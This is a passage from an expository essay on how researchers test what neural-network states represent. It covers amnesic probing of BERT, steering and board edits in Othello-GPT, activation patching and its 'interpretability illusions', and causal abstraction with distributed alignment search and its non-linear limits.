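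This problem can arise even when two properties are unrelated, because they can still share a vehicle, and it doesn't arise for correlated properties that have separate vehicles. Correlation can make the problem worse, because it may be impossible to change one property without changing the other. Harding accepts that in some of these cases it may be indeterminate which of the two the state represents.

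Nobody can train a probe for every property, so researchers have to approximate. Harding suggests controlling for the properties in plausible rival explanations, keeping the edit as small as possible, and comparing it with random edits of the same size.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind on BERT in 2020. They trained a linear probe for a property on the states from which BERT predicts words, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

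They also ran two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to check whether losing the property could account for the damage.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
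|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Probes could easily find the starts and ends of phrases, yet removing this information made the predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt the predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and raw accuracy is a crude measure when guessing alone gets 86% of named entities right. But the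 phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model can contain easily decodable information without using it.

That finding applies only to the task in which BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, so that BERT had to work them out from context, its accuracy before any removal was 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it to 56.9% and removing phrase ends to 56.2%, while random removal left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that BERT made some use of phrase boundaries when the words were hidden.

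The large effects at the top of the table are less secure. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions from BERT's states, which have only 768 numbers each, so very little of each state can have survived. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. For grammatical relations, word prediction fell to 9% after the targeted removal and to 5% after the random one. For the 45 parts of speech, it fell to 15% and 5%. Random removal did more damage in both cases, so by the experiment's own standard these results are no evidence that BERT used either property.

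They then tried a gentler method called mean projection. For each label, it subtracts the average state of all other words from the average state of the words with that label, and removes only the resulting direction. For grammatical relations, this removed 41 directions instead of 779. Accuracy fell from 94% to 79% when they removed grammatical relations, to 65% when they removed the 45 parts of speech, and to 87% when they removed the set of 12. Removing equal numbers of random directions left it at 94% every time. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about the property, left accuracy at 87%, 71% and 90%, respectively.

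So BERT did use all three properties, but the original figures for how much were far too high. For grammatical relations, the loss fell from 87 percentage points to 15 with one method and 7 with the other. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data to retest phrase boundaries. The original result for these is less vulnerable to this flaw, since removing too much makes unused information look useful, not the reverse. It could still be wrong, because all three methods remove only what a linear probe can find, and later nonlinear steps might use the rest.

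### Adding a direction

Instead of removing a direction, a researcher can push the state along it:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

This is called steering, and the number *α* sets the size of the push. The researcher predicts how the output should change if the input had a different property, then checks whether steering changes it that way. If it does, the state's position along the direction controls the output as expected from the proposed content. Random damage is much more likely to make the output worse than to produce that specific change.

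Harding uses a version of this idea to test for misrepresentation. Her "correct intervention" pushes the predictions of all plausible probes towards the true label without changing other properties. If the output improves, the state had misrepresented the property. For the sentence about John and the waltzes, we would push the state for "waltzes" towards "noun" and check whether BERT became more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

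The classic experiment with edits that change a property used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million random legal games of Othello. The model received only the names of squares, such as C4, without the rules or a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A two-layer probe could recover the contents of the board from the model's internal states, with an error rate of 1.7% per square at the best layer. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%.

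To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its internal state until the probe reported a changed colour on one square, then let the model continue. If the edited board allowed *N* legal moves, they took the model's *N* most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as a mistake. Over 1,000 test positions, the original predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes when judged against the edited board. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

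This is strong evidence that the model acts on the correlation. The researchers chose each edit for its effect on the probe, not on the moves, so the moves were an independent check. The model also can't have memorised people's moves for boards that never occur.

It did not show what the model's internal states represented about each square. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75% for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty.

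A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Working out its colour therefore means combining whose turn it is with whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". This is the same kind of problem as working out whether an odd number of units are on, which a linear probe can't do. The earlier linear probes failed because they were looking for colour instead of "mine" or "yours".

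Nanda and colleagues then steered the model by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier, more complicated edits. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

At any single move, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so the original edits were consistent with both descriptions. Adding a fixed direction for "mine" is a sharper test, because it should make a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's. The low error rate is what one would expect if the model tracks who owns each disc.

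Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves, because from about the middle of the game it sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. But edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 mistakes on average.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching internal states to the board without labelled examples, and find that the models learned similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. It shows that the first result wasn't peculiar to one model, but similar encodings are still correlational evidence. The evidence that a model uses its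 encoding still comes mainly from the edits.

### Swapping in a value from another input

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the new value comes from a real run of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the sentences "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves one component's output. She then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, but replaces that component's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

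A researcher can also swap the value along only one direction *v*. If *h*_A is the state for the first sentence and *h*_B the state for the second, the edited state is

*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (*h*_A·*v* − *h*_B·*v*)*v*

which has the first sentence's value along *v* and is otherwise the same as *h*_B.

A positive result means that the difference between the two saved values is enough to produce the difference in the answer. If the researcher replaces a component's whole value, both values are ones the component takes on ordinary inputs, unlike the values most steering produces. A single swap tests only one part of a network's algorithm, but researchers can test a hypothesis about the whole algorithm by repeating such swaps for several components.

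In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used swaps on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each pair of prompts differed only in the names. Munigety copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from one run into the other, one head at a time. Copying the output of a single head in layer 9 fully restored the original run's preference for the right name. Earlier research on the same task had identified the same head.

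Harding sees two limits to this method. The inputs must differ in only one property, which is easy to arrange with names but hard with most features of language. The researcher must also assume that the copied state represents its own input correctly. A swap tests how the model would behave if its state were the one produced by another sentence, which may differ from how it would behave if its state were correct for this one.

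### When an edit creates the effect it seems to find

Any edit can push a state to a value that the network never produces by itself. Suppose a unit's value is always between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it, which leaves a number between −1 and 1. If a researcher ablates the unit by setting it to zero, the result is −10, and the output may be nonsense even if the unit's normal variation hardly matters. Harding warns that such effects can grow with every layer between the edit and the output. It is safer to set the unit to its average value or to swap in its value from another input.

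Swapping along a single direction has a less obvious problem, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a tiny network that outputs its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, respectively.

| Unit | Value for input 1 | Value for input 5 | Weight on the output |
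|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Only unit 3 contributes to the output. Unit 1 tracks the input but can't affect the output, and unit 2 is always zero, although changing its value would change the output.

Suppose we swap only the value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines units 1 and 2 equally, from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1. The two runs differ by 4 on unit 1 and don't differ on unit 2. The swap spreads this difference over both units, so the state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the network's normal output for input 5, although the edit never touched unit 3. The swap used the information in unit 1 to activate a path through unit 2 that is inactive in every normal run. Replacing units 1 and 2 completely gives the state (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so swapping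 the whole component reveals the problem in this example.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 on sentences about Mary and John. They searched for directions that would change the answer when swapped, and found one that seemed to encode the order of the two names. But it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. Such a search doesn't distinguish dormant paths from real ones. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, so they don't reject the method as a whole.

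In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped invent the method, dispute the word "illusion". They regard these cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test for an illusion wrongly flags good directions. The test splits a direction into a part that can't affect the next step and a remainder, then checks whether swapping only the remainder has a much weaker effect than swapping the whole direction.

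They apply this test to unit 3, which everyone agrees is the real path in the tiny network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along only the second part changes it from 1 to 1.8, so unit 3 would count as an illusion under this test.

However, this result depends on the length of the remainder. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length less than one, so a swap along it moves the state less than a swap along a unit vector would. If we rescale it to length one, the swap produces the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The misleading direction leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. The tiny network is too simple for this test to distinguish good directions from bad ones.

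Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. In these layers, the swap changed the model's answer to the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In other work, Wu and colleagues reached about 85% on a different task. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the swap weakened the model's preference for the right name, which can change a lot without changing the answer. The GPT-2 example is therefore weaker than the tiny network might suggest.

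A state represents what it does because some correlation helps explain the network's success. In the tiny network, unit 2 is zero for every input, so a path through it explains none of that success, whatever happens when a researcher switches it on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that an explanation can predict the same outputs as a model without matching the steps by which the model reaches them. Similarly, the swap along units 1 and 2 produces the right output through steps the network does not itself use.

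### When another component takes over

Interventions can also miss a component's real role. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study of large language models by McGrath and others, in which ablating one component activated later components that were normally dormant. If the later components compensate well, the output barely changes, and the ablated component looks useless.

When Li and colleagues changed a square in Othello-GPT's representation of the board at one layer, the next layer could partly undo the change, because it also drew on unedited information from earlier moves. They got their best results by repeating the edit at five layers in a row. A researcher who edited only one layer might have concluded that the model made little use of the board.

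A small effect can be hard to interpret. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found 15 features that each responded strongly to a particular name. Before conversion to probabilities, the model's score for the right name was normally 3.7 points higher than its score for the wrong one. Ablating one of these features lowered the preference for its name by 0.7 points. That is a specific effect in the expected direction, but with all 15 features ablated at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts.

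The model may have backups for these features, or the features may only ever have had a minor role. Together, the 15 features accounted for 31% of the variance in the state, so much of the other activity could also have carried the names. The most selective features tended to have the weakest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This result comes from a few features in one small model, but it is another sign that a strong correlation is a poor guide to whether the model uses a feature. The effects also became much weaker on prompts with new wording or new names, even where the features responded as before.

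To look for backups, Harding suggests using the model's own output layer to convert the state after each layer into a prediction, then checking how the edit changes each prediction. If a component matters and a later one makes up for its loss, the predictions should get worse and then recover.

### Fixing the snow unit

The wolf classifier has no backups, so the test is simple. If a researcher fixes the snow unit at "on", the classifier outputs "wolf" for all 1,000 pictures and gets 500 right, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Fixing the unit at "off" also lowers accuracy to 50%. A fixed unit carries no information, so the drop in accuracy means the classifier must have been using the information the unit carried before.

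This edit doesn't quite meet Harding's ablate condition, because a probe that reads "on" as snow is as certain as before, though now wrong about half the pictures. Setting the unit halfway between "on" and "off" would make the probe uncertain, but the classifier would still give every picture the same output and would again be right 50% of the time.

The control condition is a more serious obstacle, because the unit carried information about both snow and wolves, and the edit removed both. No edit to a single on/off unit can remove one and keep the other. Accuracy falls to 50% whether the classifier has lost its evidence about the animal (if the unit represents snow) or its conclusion about the animal (if the unit represents wolves). The experiment therefore shows that the classifier uses the unit, but gives no reason to think the unit represents one rather than the other.

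## Matching the network to an algorithm whose parts have known meanings

We can also find out what a state represents by working out its role in the network's whole computation. Suppose a network carries out an algorithm, and we already know what each step of the algorithm is about. The part of the network that corresponds to a step would then inherit that step's content. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They take the content of the inputs and outputs for granted and ask how the states in between get theirs.

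In one example, a circuit takes in two shapes and two faces. One of its internal variables is 1 if the faces have the same expression and 0 if they don't. This variable meets all three of Harding's criteria: it carries information about the expressions, the circuit uses that information to work out its answer, and the variable can be wrong, because someone could set it to 0 while both faces are smiling. If a network carries out the same algorithm, the units that correspond to this variable also represent whether the expressions match.

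This only helps if we can say when a network carries out an algorithm. Matching outputs are not enough, so the theory of causal abstraction also requires that corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects.

### Comparing two causal models

A causal model is a set of variables **V** together with a set of rules *F*, one for each variable, that compute its value from the values of others:

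*M* = (**V**, *F*)

Algorithms and neural networks both fit this description. In a network, the variables are the units, and the rules are the weighted sums and simple functions that produce the units' values. An intervention replaces one or more rules, usually by fixing a variable at some value. Run(*M*, *i*) stands for the values of all the variables in *M* after intervention *i*.

An exact transformation relates a detailed model *L*, such as a network, to a simpler model *H*, such as an algorithm. It consists of two translations. One, *τ*, turns the values in *L* into values in *H*, and the other, *ω*, turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. For every intervention *i* in a chosen set, they must satisfy

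*τ*(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, *ω*(*i*))

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same values as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable *X* of the algorithm has its own group of units, Π_X, and gets its value *x* from that group alone:

*x* = *π*_X(values of the units in Π_X)

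No unit belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none.

### A network that compares two pairs

The circuit tests whether two pairs show the same relation. It outputs "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. Psychologists have used this task since the 1980s to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The inputs *A*₁ to *A*₄ are each 0 or 1. *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, and the output *C* is 1 ("yes") if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

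Geiger, Harding and Icard also built a small network by hand that does the same task. It uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, its first hidden layer is

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄)
*h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is therefore 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer compares these sums:

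*k*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)
*k*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)
*k*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂)
*k*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄)

The output is

*y* = ReLU(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄)

and the network's answer is "yes" if *y* is zero. If both pairs match, every hidden unit is zero and so is *y*. If neither matches, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero. If only one pair matches, the sum is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is "no".

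The paper omits the minus signs from the last two weights, but without them the network would give the wrong answer whenever neither pair matched. The weights are negative in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the source of the example. In that paper, each object is a random pair of numbers, so two mismatched pairs can differ by different amounts. The subtracted terms keep the network from answering "no" because of this difference. If the inputs were only 0 and 1, *k*₁ and *k*₂ would be enough.

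We match the network to the circuit by grouping *h*₁ with *h*₂ and setting *B*₁ = 1 if they are equal and *B*₁ = 0 if they aren't. We do the same with *h*₃, *h*₄ and *B*₂. The output *y* corresponds to *C*, and the second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. The match ignores some details. For example, *h*₁ and *h*₂ record which of the two inputs is larger, but the circuit has no variable for that.

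An interchange intervention can now test whether the network matches the algorithm. The base input is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the replacement values for *h*₁ and *h*₂ come from a run on (1, 1, 0, 1), whose first two entries are equal.

| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Network's answer | *B*₁, *B*₂ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
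| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) with *h*₁, *h*₂ from (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |

Both original runs give "no", so the swap can't have produced "yes" by copying the other run's answer. The network combined one run's first comparison with the other run's second comparison, as the circuit would. The 16 possible inputs give 256 such swaps, and the network and circuit agree on all of them. On this account, *h*₁ and *h*₂ together represent whether the first pair matches.

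The agreement between the network and the circuit covers only values that the units take on real inputs. No input sets both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 1. If someone sets them that way by hand, they are equal, so they should mean "match". But their sum is 2, and with a matching second pair the network answers "no" where the circuit answers "yes". The translation therefore has to leave the meaning of such values undefined.

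### Rotating the activation space

A network that learns its weights is unlikely to sort its variables into separate units this neatly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units are

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
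*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and it answers "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others, so the network is always right.

Suppose we treat *h*₁ as the first input and *h*₂ as the second. On the input (0, 1), *h*₁ is −0.34 and *h*₂ is 0.94. Replacing *h*₁ with 0.60, its value on (1, 1), should make the answer "true", since both inputs would now count as 1. But the two units then sum to only 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

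The mismatch disappears if we use directions instead of units. Apart from rounding, the state's value along (0.94, 0.34) is *x*₁ and its value along (−0.34, 0.94) is *x*₂, so the network represents its two inputs separately, along axes rotated 20 degrees from the units. Swapping the value along the first direction changes the state from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The new coordinates add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

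Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and how many directions to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. She then makes a set of examples, each with a base input, one or more other inputs and a variable to swap. Making the swap in the algorithm gives the correct answer for each example.

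The method next learns an orthogonal matrix *R*, which rotates the activation space (and may also flip it). It uses *R* to rotate the states for both inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from one state to the other, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts *R*, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. We can also apply it to the wolf classifier by copying the snow unit's value from one picture into the network as it processes another. The output then follows the snow in the first picture. An algorithm that checks for snow and then outputs "wolf" or "husky" agrees with the classifier on every swap, while one that identifies the animal and then names it agrees on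 90%. This favours the view that the unit represents snow, unless it represents wolves and the remaining 10% are its errors.

### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the equality task, with random lists of numbers as the objects. It was perfectly accurate on objects it hadn't seen. They compared it with three algorithms that all solve the task but compute different things along the way. These are the scores for a network with 16 units per layer, with eight directions for each variable:

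| What the algorithm computes before the answer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| A copy of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A score of about 0.50 is no better than guessing. The first layer perfectly fits the algorithm that compares both pairs. Without a rotation, the best score there was 0.73. The poor scores in later layers may mean that the network has already combined the two comparisons into its answer. These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same data used to train the rotation, so they don't show how well the match extends to new examples.

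A variable in the algorithm can match part of the network with a perfect score and still be mislabelled. In a second experiment, the researchers used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The matching algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and it scored 100% at one layer. But a second rotation split the directions for this variable into two sets, one for each word, and swapping a single word's identity scored up to 98%. The layer apparently held the two words, and the network had not yet worked out the relation between them. The first test couldn't detect this because swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation. When the researchers tried a similar split on the equality network's state for the first pair, they scored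 only 0.51, which supports their view that this network encoded the relation itself.

### When the mapping does the work

All of this assumes that a network is unlikely to match an algorithm by accident. Philosophers have worried about this since Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on loose accounts of what counts as carrying out a computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that, to carry out a computation, a system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise.

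Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement isn't enough either. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the theory permits any reversible mapping. If researchers may use any of them, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
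- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why a perfect match is always possible. Since a state identifies its input, a complicated enough mapping can extract whatever the algorithm would compute from that input. After a swap, the mapping can pick a state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. The mapping therefore performs the algorithm's computation itself, using only the states the network supplies.

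A second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard matches the original circuit even though no part of it compares the second pair by itself. Its variable *D*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. *D*₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂. If the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. In general, the second pair matches exactly when *D*₁ = *D*₂. If we rewrite the state (*D*₁, *D*₂) as *D*₁ together with whether the two are equal, we get *B*₁ and *B*₂, and every swap has the same effect as in the original circuit.

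However, *D*₁ has no influence on this circuit's output, so its correlation with the first pair explains none of the circuit's success. By the standard of exploited correlations, *D*₁ represents nothing, however well it does in the swaps. Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept that the circuit carries out the original algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation lets someone fully control its behaviour in the algorithm's terms. They doubt that such a match always explains much, and they concede that causal role alone won't give us representations that help to predict new behaviour.

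Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily researchers can find these mappings in practice. They used a reversible neural network as the mapping and trained it the same way as the rotation. On the equality task, rotations again scored much worse at the third layer, but the nonlinear mapping was nearly perfect at every layer for both algorithms that compare pairs. Even on an untrained network with random weights, it scored above 80%. For the algorithm that copies the first object, its score stayed at about 50%. The researchers think the mapping was too small for that case.

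They then used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which the model has to complete with the recipient's name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the giver was named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but they could match the algorithm to models of every size. The match scored 100% for all sizes when the weights were random, and scored lower for the two smallest models after training. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they couldn't do the task, which suggests that the problem also occurs in cases beyond those the theorem covers.

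### Allowing only linear mappings

The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings such as rotations, as most researchers already do. We have some reason to expect this to work, since later layers can easily use information in linear form. Sutter and colleagues' results for the largest Pythia model also support it. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The score for linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as it should if it measures what the model has learned.

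Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these mappings may have learned some of the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already searched for rotations in untrained networks. The search achieved nothing in small networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They treat this test as a check that the method can't create new behaviour out of random structure, but the results are more reassuring for small networks than for very wide ones.

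Linear mappings could also miss algorithms that a network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Csordás and others (2024) on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols, storing each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly, while Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that encodes an algorithm's variable this way. But most of the searches they list assumed linear encodings, so those searches would probably have missed a nonlinear one.

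### Testing on new inputs

A mapping that itself carries out the algorithm's computation on the training examples may fail on unfamiliar ones. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in another experiment with names, where the mapping scored low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. The earlier perfect scores had also come from new sentences, so testing on new examples of the same kind is too weak a check.

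Geiger, Harding and Icard rely most on this reply, because they think a good explanation should let us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If she has learned the general algorithm and can tell up from down, she should also be able to do it with arrows. If she can't, whatever she uses to compare faces represents sameness only within some narrower range. They cite Huang and others (2025), who used linear mappings to find an algorithm's variables in language models and then predicted how the models would do on variants of a task. One variant changes the currency of a price that the model has to place between two numbers.

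The test doesn't exclude every bad match. The rewriting of *D*₁ and *D*₂ works for all 16 possible inputs of 0s and 1s, so testing more of them can't expose it. Researchers can reject it because *D*₁ has no effect on the output. They also have to decide how different the new inputs should be. A network may use an algorithm for familiar names and do something else for rare ones. If the match fails only on rare names, that limits the claim about what the network's states represent but doesn't refute it.

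### Preferring simple algorithms

The last reply is to prefer simple algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, so a successful system is more likely to have learned a simple algorithm than a complex one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly connect understanding with compression, arguing that we understand observations when we have a shorter explanation that lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

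Requiring only that the algorithm be simple doesn't answer Sutter and colleagues. The algorithm they matched to random language models had a single variable with two values, and it would be hard to find a simpler one, but the mapping was complex. A better version of the reply treats the mapping as part of the explanation, so that needing an eight-layer network to connect the model to the algorithm counts heavily against the explanation.

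It is unclear how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex mapping. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it. Some have borrowed partial solutions from that debate, and Arora and others (2024) adapted control tasks to searches of this kind. Another option is to compare the simplest mapping that works on a trained network with the simplest that works on an untrained copy, which doesn't require a fixed penalty for complexity. In the largest Pythia model, nonlinear mappings with one or two layers were enough by the end of training but not at the start.

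## Choosing between properties that occur together

Even a simple mapping onto a simple algorithm may not settle what a state represents if two properties nearly always occur together. In 900 of the wolf classifier's 1,000 pictures, snow and a wolf are either both present or both absent. The classifier's description fully specifies when the unit is on and what the network then outputs, but two researchers who accept that description could still disagree about whether the unit represents snow or wolves.

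Whether the unit has made a mistake also depends on which property it represents. When a husky stands in snow and the classifier outputs "wolf", the unit is right if it represents snow and wrong if it represents wolves.

This is the disjunction problem in a practical form. If a state's content includes everything that activates it, anyone can explain away a poor wolf detector's errors by calling it a detector of wolves or huskies in snow. But some networks contain reliable snow detectors, and we can't tell from the lack of errors under the label "snow" whether this network is one of them.

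Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's visual system that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. The frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are often flies, so the state that causes the snap correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. The frog will also snap at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. The state is then right if it represents small dark moving things, but wrong if it represents flies or food. If the object is an edible beetle, the state is right if it represents food but wrong if it represents flies.

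### Two tests that disagree

A researcher could separate snow from wolves by collecting 400 new pictures, 100 for each combination of animal and snow. The unit matches the presence of snow in all 400, but it matches the presence of a wolf in only 200 (the wolves in snow and the huskies without it), which is no better than guessing. In these pictures the unit carries 1 bit of information about snow and none about wolves, which is evidence that it represents snow.

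The correct intervention, which Harding uses to test for misrepresentation, points the other way. Such an edit *a* must bring the predictions of every successful and plausible probe *g* closer to the truth:

*D*(*p*(*s*) ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < *D*(*p*(*s*) ‖ *g*(*h*(*s*)))

Here *p*(*s*) is the true distribution over labels for the input *s*. It normally gives the right label a probability of 1. The edit must also meet the control condition by leaving other properties unchanged. If it then improves the output, the state misrepresented the property on that input.

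We ignore the control condition for now. To correct the unit for wolves, we switch it on for the 50 wolves without snow and off for the 50 huskies in snow. This raises the classifier's accuracy on the 1,000 original pictures from 90% to 100%. Correcting the unit for snow changes nothing, because it is already on for every picture with snow and off for every picture without it. This favours "wolf" as what the unit represents, since only misrepresentations of wolves could explain the classifier's errors.

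Neither result settles the question. Someone who thinks the unit represents wolves can object that the 400 new pictures are unlike the conditions in which the unit developed. Snow was a good sign of wolves during training, and a frog's food detector would also do badly in a laboratory full of pellets. The snow hypothesis can also explain the second result. If we switch the unit on for a wolf on bare ground, it misrepresents the ground as snowy, and this error cancels out the mistake in the next step. Both hypotheses therefore predict that the edited classifier will get every picture right.

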